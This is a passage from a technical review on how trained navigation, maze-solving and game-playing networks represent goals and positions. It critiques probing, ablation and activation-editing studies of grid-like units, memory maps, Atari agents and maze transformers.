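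Subedi and colleagues fitted linear probes to 53,556 states from 215 episodes. The probes on the teacher's layer had an R² of 1.000 for the goal's coordinates and distance and an average bearing error of 0.03°, which is unsurprising because the teacher receives the goal's position and bearing as inputs. On the student's version of the layer, R² was near zero. Yet when the researchers passed the teacher's and student's activations through the frozen action layers, the two sets of commands agreed on steering direction in 84.3% of held-out states.

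The researchers conclude that the student preserves the information needed for control without explicitly reconstructing the geometry. This is plausible because part of the training loss penalised differences between the student's and the teacher's wheel commands. Such a code would be task-relevant but would not give the goal's position in any coordinate frame.

But the two results are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation. Suppose the student's activation encoded only which side to steer towards, and that this signal was correct 84.3% of the time and readable along one direction. Suppose also that the teacher always turns towards the goal, and that goals are spread evenly from far left to far right. If the signal were always correct, a linear probe would predict the goal's left-right position with an R² of 0.75. Accounting for the errors multiplies this by (0.843 − 0.157)², giving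 about 0.35, which is still well above the near-zero score.

One possible explanation is that the student encodes the goal's side in a nonlinear form that the frozen layers can extract but a linear probe cannot. The teacher may also make many of its turns in response to obstacles rather than the goal. Finally, the probes may have overfitted the training episodes, since 215 episodes, each made up of closely related moments, provide little data for a probe with 256 inputs.

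Subedi and colleagues give no baseline for the 84.3% agreement in steering direction. If the teacher steered left in 80% of the states, a student that always steered left would agree with it 80% of the time. The wheel speeds match less closely, with correlations of 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right, so the student's commands linearly account for only 31% and 36% of the variance in the teacher's.

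A failed linear probe for goal coordinates is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information about its goal. A linear probe for the teacher's turn would test whether the student encodes the action, and a nonlinear probe for the goal's bearing would test whether the student encodes the bearing in a form that a linear probe would miss.

A goal can also influence a network's output without helping. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small readouts on ten frozen general-purpose visual models. One readout used the features of a video and a goal image to predict a movement towards the goal. Changing the goal rotated the predicted movement by 30° to 46°, but supplying the correct goal did not reliably improve progress towards it.

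Yin and colleagues also tested whether the models kept track of objects that had left the camera's view. Probes had to predict each object's direction relative to the current camera, and their average error ranged from 33° to 71°. Performance on this task correlated more strongly with how well probes could read the camera's pose (a rank correlation of 0.76) than with depth accuracy (at most 0.43). This makes geometric sense, because finding the egocentric direction of an unseen object requires relating the current viewpoint to an earlier one. Fast3R performed best, but its training data included some of the test scenes, which may partly explain its lead.

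### Memory on a real robot

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied agents that drive a fast-moving robot over 262 episodes in a real building. The agent receives its goal as a distance and direction from its starting position, which stay constant throughout the episode. This coordinate frame is fixed to the world during an episode but changes between episodes. The agent also receives camera images, range readings and two estimates of its own position in the same frame. To drive towards the goal, it has to convert the goal's position into egocentric coordinates.

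The experiment cannot show whether reward alone would produce this conversion. During the agent's training, the researchers also trained a linear output to predict the goal's current position relative to the agent from the agent's memory, using correct answers from the simulator. Any linear code for the egocentric goal may therefore result from this supervision.

Janny and colleagues probed for other quantities, including the robot's path over the next 20 steps (about 6 seconds), which they predicted from a single memory state. A linear probe was off by 0.77 metres on average. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the action just before each predicted moment, although these inputs gave it information about the future. They interpret the results as evidence of a learned model of the robot's motion and a short-range plan. However, the agent receives its current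 position and velocity as inputs, and they did not compare the probe with a baseline that simply continues the present motion.

They also changed the simulated robot's dynamics. Altering how quickly it responded to commands reduced success almost as much as comparable disturbances to its wheel-based position estimates. The agent had clearly adapted to one kind of motion, but this does not show that it predicted its motion internally, because a policy with only well-tuned reactions could also fail when the robot responds differently.

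Another probe reconstructed which parts of the floor were free in a 3-metre square centred on the robot. The reconstructions matched the building well, except in the sensors' blind spot. Janny and colleagues also combined many of these local maps into a larger floor plan. For the real robot, they placed each one using the robot's onboard position estimates, so the combined plan is evidence of local, agent-centred maps in memory, but not of a map of the whole building.

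To test whether the agent needs its memory, they reset it to zero during real episodes:

| When the researchers erased the memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
| Within 2 metres of the goal (the standard setting) | 100% |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% |

Each setting had at most 20 episodes, so the difference between 100% and 75% is about five episodes. Janny and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent forgetting where it has already been and getting stuck.

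These ablations are weak evidence about how the agent encodes the goal, because each time the researchers erased the memory, they also reset the coordinate frame to the robot's current position and heading. At that moment, the goal input is the egocentric goal, so the agent loses its memory of the building but receives a fresh direction to the target. Either erasing the memory or resetting the frame could have helped the agent stop in the right place, so the cause of the improvement from 40% to 100% is also unclear.

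Agents that follow written route instructions also rely on memory. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four such agents, all built on large models that process images and text. They blurred parts of the input and measured how far the agent's planned path changed in position and angle. Blurring remembered images generally had more effect later in a route. Depending on the agent, 48% to 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels in the current view lay in regions that people had marked as relevant, so the agents respond to useful landmarks but also to many other parts of the image.

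Blurring a landmark removes both its appearance and its location, so blurring cannot show which one the agent uses. Makowski and colleagues also edited the agent's activations by adding the average activation difference between examples of two behaviours. This improved performance in unfamiliar real-world settings without retraining. Such an edit can promote a behaviour even if the edited direction does not encode the goal's location.

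## Grid-like units and remembered maps

World-fixed codes appear most clearly in networks that must track their own position. Researchers have trained some of these networks only to report their location, and others to navigate buildings without vision.

### Path integration, place cells and grid cells

An animal that walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north can add up its steps and head straight back to its starting point, 5 metres away. Updating a position estimate from one's own movements is called *path integration*, and rodents can do it without external cues.

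Two types of neuron seem to be involved. *Place cells*, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is in one or a few places. *Grid cells*, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. A grid cell fires at these points whichever way the animal is moving, so its activity is an absolute feature. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) presents a circuit model that takes in a rat's velocity and heading and produces a response that depends on the rat's absolute position.

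One grid cell cannot identify a place, because it is equally active at every point of its lattice. But grid cells come in groups called *modules*, and each module has a different spacing. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. For example, one module might repeat every 3 metres along a 12-metre corridor and another every 4. At 2 metres, the positions within the two cycles are (2, 2), and at 9 metres they are (0, 1). No two points in the corridor have the same pair.

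An agent at 2 metres with a goal at 9 can subtract its own pair from the goal's, wrapping around within each cycle, and get (1, 3). The only displacements that fit are 7 metres forward and 5 metres back, and going back would take the agent out of the corridor. The agent can therefore find the way to the goal by comparing two absolute codes, which neuroscientists call *vector-based navigation*.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains that the shared lattice also makes path integration simple. Wherever the animal is in the room, when it steps north, the next cell to fire in a module is the one whose lattice lies one step further north.

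### Networks trained to report position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to path-integrate, which meant computing a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. They plotted each unit's average activity against the animal's location. Some units had several evenly spaced peaks, while others had parallel bands or responded along one wall. The peaks formed mostly rectangular lattices in a square arena and lattices closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas real grid cells usually keep a triangular lattice even in a square room.

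This network's input and output both use the world frame. The input direction is a compass direction, so the network only has to add speed × cos(direction) to x and speed × sin(direction) to y.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) gave their network inputs more like an animal's. It received its starting position, then only its forward and turning speeds. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, which signal the compass direction an animal faces. After 15 seconds in an arena 2.2 metres square, its position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

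The network had 512 linear units between its recurrent layer and its output. During training, the researchers silenced a random half of them at each time step, a technique called dropout. They then gave each unit a *gridness* score. The usual method compares a unit's activity map with shifted copies of itself to see where the pattern repeats. For a triangular lattice, the resulting map looks the same when turned by 60° or 120° but not by 30°, 90° or 150°, and the score measures this difference. Of the 512 units, 129 (25%) scored significantly higher than shuffled maps. Their grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres. Without dropout or a similar constraint, no grid-like units appeared.

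Training a network to output place-cell activity trains it to output absolute position, just as training it on x and y coordinates does. If it succeeds, the layer before a linear output must encode that position in some form, so these experiments do not show that networks are biased toward absolute codes. The lattice was surprising because the researchers had not explicitly trained the networks to produce one.

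### Replacing and silencing the goal code

Banino and colleagues also tested whether an agent could navigate with such a code. They connected their network to a second recurrent network, which learned from reward to choose actions. This policy network received the linear layer's current activity and, once the agent had found the goal, a copy of the layer's activity at the goal.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced this stored goal code with one from a different place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there. This closed-loop interchange intervention is good evidence that the policy steered by an absolute code. If the code had specified an egocentric direction, the agent would have kept turning, as in the earlier example of a clamped wind code.

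However, the swap replaced the activity of the whole linear layer, which also contained border and head-direction units, so it does not show that the grid-like units were responsible. The architecture also gave the policy network both the current and goal codes, so comparing them was an obvious solution.

Banino and colleagues silenced the most grid-like units in the goal code and, for comparison, units that were not grid-like. Silencing the grid-like units did more harm to the agent's performance and to the policy network's representation of quantities such as distance to the goal. The main article gives only the direction of these effects, and their size is in the supplement. The comparison also depends on how well the two groups of units match in other respects. If the grid-like units carried more information about place, silencing them would do more harm whatever the shape of their activity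 maps.

A control agent that used place-cell activity instead of the grid code performed worse, although both codes were absolute. Decoders recovered the goal's distance and compass direction less accurately from its policy network, with correlations lower by 0.17 and 0.22, respectively. The form of an absolute code can therefore matter as well as its reference frame.

### Grids that depend on the target

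Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that path integration does not explain the lattices. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the activation function, the optimiser and how the target output encoded position. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's gridness score passed a threshold. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grids.

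| Target output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar coordinates | None |
| One smooth bump of activity per output unit | None |
| Bump with an inhibitory surround (difference of Gaussians) | Rarely |
| Bump with a normalised surround (difference of softmaxes) | Yes, with suitable widths |
| The same, with varied widths and several bumps per unit | None |

Cueva and Wei had found lattices with x and y as targets, but their training also included noise and a penalty on activity.

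The surround matters because it favours a particular spacing. Any pattern across the floor is a sum of waves of different lengths. If the target is a bump of width σ_E minus a wider bump of width σ_I, and both bumps have the same total, the strength of waves with spatial frequency k is proportional to

exp(−σ_E² k² / 2) − exp(−σ_I² k² / 2)

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and then falls. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the peak is at one cycle every 78 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles that spacing. A plain bump has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so it has no peak at any finite spacing.

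Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the target bumps set the spacing of the grids, and that almost every network with grids had only one module. They also found that several earlier papers described bumps of equal height, while their code used the normalised version. Bumps of equal height produced no grids. Results were erratic even in the range that theory favoured. In a search of 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussians targets, only one produced better grids than the normalised targets did, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

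Real place cells have no inhibitory surround, vary in size and often fire in several places, so the targets that produced grids were unrealistic in the respects that mattered most. Banino and colleagues' network used plain bumps as targets, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that its hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

### The dispute in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington list a published reply by Sorscher and colleagues, whose models were the main target of the criticism, and two further rebuttals by Schaeffer and colleagues. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could use the settings that work. They see the unrealistic targets as a more serious problem.

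They still conclude that path integration is part of the explanation. Models that only have to represent position can produce triangular lattices, but the axes of these lattices fall into two groups 30° apart, which does not happen in real grid-cell modules. When the model must also path-integrate, the axes line up.

Other researchers have obtained grids by requiring that small steps of equal length in the room change the network's activity by the same amount, whatever their direction. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), hexagonal grids emerged under this geometric constraint in several types of recurrent network.

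Dorrell and Whittington also computed the best codes for position when neurons are scarce and activity cannot be negative. They compared a linear training objective, which keeps rewarding the network for separating two places that are already easy to tell apart, with a nonlinear one, which does not.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
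| Nonlinear | Cells that fire in several irregular places | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases. Every code in the table is absolute, because position was the target and the models were bound to have some absolute code. The dispute is therefore about which kind of absolute code a network learns and why.

The presence of grid units does not show that a network uses them. Dorrell and Whittington cite two groups, led by Schøyen and Pettersen, who found that standard recurrent networks can path-integrate without grid units. The networks seem to rely instead on units with band-like activity maps. According to a later analysis by Chu and colleagues, the network splits movement across the floor into two fixed directions and tracks each with its own ring of band-like units. It then builds the grid from the bands because the training objective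 favours a grid. The bands are also an absolute code, but a researcher who looked only for grids would have attributed the behaviour to the wrong units. In mice, by contrast, path integration gets worse when a genetic change disrupts the grid cells.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) rewarded their agents only for approaching and reaching a goal in simulated houses. They did not train the agents to output a position or a map.

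The agents have no camera or touch sensor. At each step they receive the goal's position and their own position and heading, all measured relative to their starting position and heading, plus a signal that they are close to the goal. As with Janny and colleagues' robot, the position input is absolute only within an episode, and finding that position in the agent's memory would show little because the agent is given it as input.

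A memory of the walls would be more interesting, because the agent can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position has not changed as expected. A linear probe of the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision.

The agents reached the goal in 95% of episodes in buildings they had never encountered. Their path efficiency was 62.9% (the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero). A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when it was always told the better way around. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps.

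Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single building, with the same coordinates in every episode. These agents memorised the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that building, but never in a new one. When the coordinates stay the same throughout training, an agent can tie its actions to absolute positions and does not need to learn how to explore.

To test whether the agent's memory contained a map, the researchers trained a nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from its final memory. The overlap between the drawn and true plans (the area shared by both divided by the area covered by either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. The decoder also relied on patterns common to houses. For example, when the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

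The memory may hold an egocentric map even though the decoder draws the plan in world-fixed axes. A nonlinear decoder could use the agent's position and heading to rotate and shift such a map into place. As with the basis-function units described earlier, the same activity may support both an egocentric and a world-fixed reading.

The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Compared with an untrained network, the trained one had slightly lower overlap (40.1% vs. 42.9%) but higher accuracy when free and blocked space counted equally (61.8% vs. 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them.

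### Transplanting a memory

The researchers then tested whether the memory could help another agent. When an agent reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they placed at the original starting point. The second agent had the same architecture but was trained separately to use such memories. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

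The memory accounts for only part of this gain. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path, scored about 13 points below 85.0% but still about 9 points above the first agent. One reason is that the second agents attempted only trips that the first agent had completed, which by itself would raise the first agent's score to about 66%. The 13 points are therefore a better estimate of the memory's contribution than the full gain.

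The memory was just as useful for the return trip from the goal to the start. The second agent skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. A map would explain these shortcuts, but a recording of the first agent's moves would not.

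The transplant does not show which frame the map uses, because the second agent started with the first agent's coordinate system and final heading. If the memory held an egocentric map centred on the goal, the second agent would only need to shift it by the displacement between the goal and the start. It could compute that displacement from its inputs and learn to apply the shift during training. A better test would be to turn the second agent by 90° at the start, without retraining it. The remembered walls would stay in the right places if the map used the episode's fixed frame, but would at first be rotated by 90° if the map were egocentric.

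The memory was also selective. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found that the agent made at least one excursion, a loop back to roughly where it had been, in 62% of them. A decoder of past positions made larger errors for positions on these loops than for the rest of the path. This suggests that the task influences which places the memory stores, even if it stores them in world-fixed coordinates.

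### Altering the memory of a maze navigator

Jin and Jia edited parts of an agent's memory in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025). The agent moves up, down, left or right through random 10-by-10 mazes. It sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it and has a recurrent layer of 128 units. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can find a shorter route on the next attempt.

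To decide what to edit, the researchers drew each path as a 21-by-21 image. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find combinations of hidden units that varied together with combinations of pixels. Each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.8. The images mainly captured a path's direction, along with its shape and length, so the selected dimensions tracked these features.

Jin and Jia then inserted a hidden state that corresponded to an efficient route, either whole or with some dimensions replaced by random values. They measured how long the agent took to settle on a route:

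| Hidden state | Typical number of steps |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 250 |
| Whole state from an efficient route | 50 |
| Selected dimensions from that state, the rest random | 50 |
| Selected dimensions random, the rest from that state | 250 |

The selected dimensions accounted for almost all the benefit of the inserted memory. According to the paper's introduction, disturbing them doubled path length and halved success, but the results section gives only the settling times. Randomising the selected dimensions returned the agent to its normal speed rather than making it fail. These dimensions therefore seem to store a route through a particular maze, not a general ability to navigate.

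The experiment cannot distinguish absolute from egocentric directions, because the agent never turns. Its view and its moves always line up with the maze, so "left" is the same direction in both frames. Some of the selected dimensions may also encode actions rather than space. The researchers built a control network by constraining part of the hidden state to produce the right actions and making the rest random, and the first few correlations for this network were strong too.

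### Place or planned path?

A unit whose activity map resembles a place cell's may also help encode something other than location. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents with egocentric views and movements to reach a hidden target that was always in the same corner of the same arena. Units with consistent activity maps appeared early in training, before the agents had fully developed their strategies. But a comparison of trajectories through the same location showed that the units' joint activity encoded the agent's planned trajectory rather than its immediate location.

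*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) shows that place-like activity doesn't require coordinates. The paper's model is a graph of hidden states, each representing an observation in a particular sequence of observations and actions. It learned the layout of a room from egocentric views and movements alone, with four states for each location, one per heading. Plotting a state's activity on a floor plan produces a place field, but the model plans routes by following links between states and never computes a location.

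A researcher can test whether a neural network encodes only place by bringing the agent to the same spot, facing the same way, by different routes and with different goals. A pure place code should stay the same, while a code for recent history or the planned path should change.

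## Mazes and arcade games given in fixed coordinates

A network that plays an arcade game usually receives the scene in fixed screen coordinates, as an image or a list of positions. Maze solvers often receive text that names each cell. An absolute feature in such a network may just copy the input, so it is more informative to test whether the network has learned to compute relative features from it, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball.

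### Anchor-relative coordinates

The game-playing agents of Derstroff and colleagues receive a list of objects instead of an image. In the usual form of such a list, each object has a position and a velocity on the screen. Derstroff and colleagues replace both with values relative to one chosen object, the anchor. For positions they use the formula from the first section, with the anchor in place of the agent. Velocities work the same way:

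relative velocity = R(−φ) · (v_object − v_anchor)

Here φ is the anchor's heading. In Atari games the anchor is normally the object the player controls. A paddle has no meaningful heading, so no rotation is applied and only the subtractions remain. The Atari results are therefore evidence about shifts of the scene, not about rotations.

The researchers trained a transformer, a type of network that compares the items in its input with one another, on 13 Atari games with each kind of input. To compare games, they rescaled the scores:

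normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Over the middle half of the runs, the transformer averaged 0.54 with absolute inputs and 1.10 with relative ones. A simpler feedforward network improved from 0.62 to 0.77 with the same change. An agent that saw only the pixels scored 0.69, which is higher than the transformer scored with exact screen coordinates.

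The benefit varies a lot between games. In Asterix, the relative transformer scored about 20 times as high as the absolute one. In Breakout the two were nearly equal, and in Pong the absolute one did better. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that Pong is harder without absolute positions, which makes sense because the ball bounces off walls at fixed heights.

### Playing on a shifted screen

After training, the researchers shifted the game within the frame by adding the same offset to every object's coordinates. The transformer's average scores were:

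| Game | Absolute, original | Absolute, shifted | Relative, original | Relative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10,848 | 3,388 | 213,542 | 187,259 |
| Breakout | 323 | 98 | 330 | 309 |
| Pong | 18 | −15 | 13 | 14 |
| Tennis | 12 | −8 | 18 | 16 |

The shift does not change the relative inputs at all, so the differences between the last two columns are due to chance.

Breakout and Pong are the most informative games because the absolute agent had learned to play them well. If it had used only the ball's position relative to the paddle, the shift would have made no difference. It must therefore have relied on absolute positions to some extent.

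A network that fails when the whole image is shifted may still have learned to subtract. In Pong, the player's paddle moves up and down but stays at the same horizontal position, so the network can learn the horizontal distance between paddle and ball from the ball's x alone. Suppose the paddle is at x = 140 and the ball at x = 100, so they are 40 apart. If everything shifts right by 5, the ball is at 105 and the network would compute a distance of 35, although the true distance is still 40. The same network might still subtract heights correctly, because both heights varied in training. An agent's bounce predictions could also fail after a shift, because the walls are no longer where they were in training.

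The pixel-based agent lost 88% of its score when the picture shifted, more than either absolute object-based agent. Evidently, seeing the whole scene was not enough for it to learn relative positions.

Derstroff and colleagues also tested altered versions of the games. The transformer lost 30% of its score with absolute inputs and 4% with relative ones, while the feedforward network lost 62% and 7%. Many of these alterations don't change the coordinate frame. Hiding the opponent in Pong, for example, lowered the absolute transformer's score from 18 to −20 but didn't affect the relative one's. The opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so the absolute agent may have learned to use the paddle's position in place of the ball's. The 30% loss is therefore evidence of fragile features in general, and the shift test is better evidence about reference frames.

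Longer training does not necessarily overcome the difficulty of learning from absolute coordinates. In simulated table football, after about 6.6 billion training steps, a transformer given absolute positions scored only 73 of 50,000 goals against one given positions relative to the ball. But it also lost heavily to a feedforward network with absolute inputs, so its coordinate frame cannot be the only reason it played badly.

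All of this evidence comes from the agents' scores. Derstroff and colleagues did not examine activations, so nobody knows whether the agents given absolute coordinates contained a partial code for relative position. A researcher could test this by looking for activity that tracks the ball's displacement from the paddle and stays the same when both objects shift together.

### Random walks and shortest paths

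Derstroff and colleagues expect relative inputs to help less when the fixed frame is part of the task. Small language models show how much this can depend on what the network has to predict. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on walks through open four-by-four grids. Each walk is a text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where the two-letter words name cells. The directions are absolute, but every grid has new random names, so the model has to work out the cells' positions.

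The foraging model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Two other models learned to write the shortest path between two cells after reading a walk that described the grid. One of these trained on walks that visited every cell exactly once. The other was the same model after further training on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

In the foraging model, a linear probe for a cell's x and y coordinates had an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8 of 12. Because the cell names are random, the model must have computed these coordinates from the moves.

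Baumgartner and colleagues then tested at which layer the model stops needing the individual moves. They asked it to complete loops, such as north, west, south and east, by naming the starting cell. At the input to a chosen layer, they set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers, but 100% at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the cells' own activations contained everything the model needed. The failures in the early layers are weaker evidence than the success at layer 8, because zeroing so many activations might have disrupted the model in other ways.

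In an interchange intervention, the researchers took the first layer's output at a direction word in one walk and inserted it at a different direction word in another. In 97.4% of trials, the model gave the cell that lay in the inserted direction from its current position. The first layer therefore passes on a step that works from any cell, and later layers combine these steps into a position.

In the last layers, groups of cells that allow the same moves replace the coordinate map. The four corners remain separate, the cells along each edge merge, and the four central cells merge, which reduces 16 cells to nine groups. This is close to the state abstraction described in the first section. The word after a cell's name is always a direction, and in a random walk the best prediction depends only on which moves are possible. The model needs the cell's absolute position to determine those moves,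 but can then discard it.

In the two shortest-path models, by contrast, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer when the researchers zeroed the direction words in the walk. Both models depended on these words throughout the network. In the first model, cells that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had almost identical activations.

This difference fits what each task requires. If a walk from the start to the goal goes east, east and north, the goal is two cells east and one north of the start, wherever the start lies. A shortest-path model can add up these moves without tracking its position in the grid, although it also has to name the cells along the way. A model that continues random walks needs information about where the edges are. Exploratory training may therefore have produced a map because position was relevant to the prediction, rather than because exploration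 favours maps in general.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, however. The models read different kinds of walks, and the shortest-path models were not trained to predict the walk itself, which may be why they never built a map of it. The ablations also used different tasks. Baumgartner and colleagues report coordinate-probe scores only for the foraging model, so the others might contain coordinates that don't appear in a plot of their main directions of variation. The second shortest-path model was not trained from scratch, so it may have kept the first one's method.

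The foraging model did much better on larger grids. It predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on five-by-five grids, whereas the two shortest-path models found 3.6% and 78% of paths between opposite edges. These figures overstate the advantage of having a map, because writing a whole path is harder than predicting one legal step.

General-purpose language models may represent positions in a less unified way. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) described five-by-five grids to a Llama 3.1 model in six formats, including coordinates, symbol drawings, and prose. Linear probes recovered the agent's and goal's cells in every format, but a probe trained on one format usually failed on another. However, some individual units correlated with the agent's absolute position across formats. Martorell did not probe for the displacement from agent to goal, which alone determines the best move in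 an open grid.

### Connections between fixed cells

In a maze, knowing the displacement to the goal is not enough to find a route, because a wall may block the direct way. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two transformers, Stan and Terry, that receive each maze as a list of connections between neighbouring cells. Each cell of the seven-by-seven grid has its own word, such as (1,2), and a semicolon follows each connection. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%.

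In the first layer of both models, some attention heads copy the names of the two connected cells to the semicolon. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer, then used decision trees to find the features that indicated each connection. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan used a pair, one specific to that connection and one active for connections in general.

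These features are absolute, because the feature for the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) does not respond to an identical connection elsewhere. They are also task-relevant, since the route depends on which cells connect. The absolute frame is unsurprising because each cell has its own name in the input. But the features need not contain coordinates, because a list of connections fully describes a maze without distances or angles.

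The researchers then edited the models' internal representations of the mazes. To add a connection, they set its feature to a high value at every semicolon. The models often took a route through the added connection, although it was not in the text. To remove a connection, the researchers set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes, and adding connections worked better than removing them.

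In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never did. The removal tests used mazes with an extra connection, and Stan cannot solve mazes with descriptions longer than those it was trained on. These failures therefore aren't evidence about whether Stan uses the features, and the evidence that removal is harder comes from Terry. Removal may be harder there because Terry's later layers can still read the cell names in the text, so zeroing the feature removes only one of two copies of the connection.

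Stan's paired code also shows how steering with a linear probe can have unintended effects. A probe for one connection finds a single direction that mixes the two features, so steering along it changes the general feature as well. Spies and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts to edit such models with probes failed.

### The cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 15 convolutional layers that takes an image of a maze as input and moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the empty corner.

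During training, going to the cheese and going to the top right almost always required the same moves, and the network learned some of each. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The distance from the cheese to the corner, an absolute quantity, predicted the mouse's choice with 77.3% accuracy. The distance from the cheese to the split, a relative quantity, predicted it about as well, with 76.1% accuracy.

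A convolutional layer produces a stack of channels, each a coarse map of the image. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high activity at the location of the cheese. These channels encode the cheese's absolute position almost by construction, because convolution preserves the layout of the image.

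The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

A stricter test is less favourable. If the channels encoded nothing except the cheese's absolute position, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The researchers measured the average change in the probabilities of all moves, over every open square of 30 mazes:

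| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

When the cheese was in the same place, the effect was still 70% as large as when it was in a random place. The cheese's location clearly matters, but the channels seem to carry other information too.

In the best-known edit, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a high positive value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. To measure this, they computed the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In small mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all eleven. At 0.65 per step, the mouse would take ten correct steps in a row only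 about 1% of the time. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in other ways.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it often made the mouse ignore the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is good evidence that the vector is specific to a place in the image. As in the transformers, the intervention worked in only one direction, since adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more often.

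### Several targets

The maze network had only one object to find. A 2026 follow-up trained a smaller convolutional network on a game called Heist, in which the agent collects blue, green and red keys in that order to reach a gem. In the first layer, some channels specialised in one colour of key or in the gem. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four items, and their overall activity depended on which item was the current target.

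In these shared channels, strongly negative activity marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an item, the activity around that place rose to nearly zero. To test this code, the experimenters built a maze with four arms and set the activations in three of them to zero, without changing the maze itself. The agent went into the fourth arm every time. It still avoided the edited arms when the experimenters moved the items around, so its choice depended on location in a frame fixed to the screen.

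Another edit, which had no spatial content, added 4.8 to every activation in one layer. The agent normally took the blue key first in 93% of trials, but after this edit it took the green key first in 94%. The network therefore seems to combine an absolute map of where to go with an overall signal for what to collect. The zeroing experiment is better evidence, because zero is well within the natural range of the activations, whereas the large offset may have worked through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

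The later layers contain less information about the current target and slightly more about the next move. Probes identified the target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer and 76.8% in the second fully connected layer. Between the same two layers, their accuracy for the correct direction of movement rose from 63.6% to 67.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Plans stored square by square

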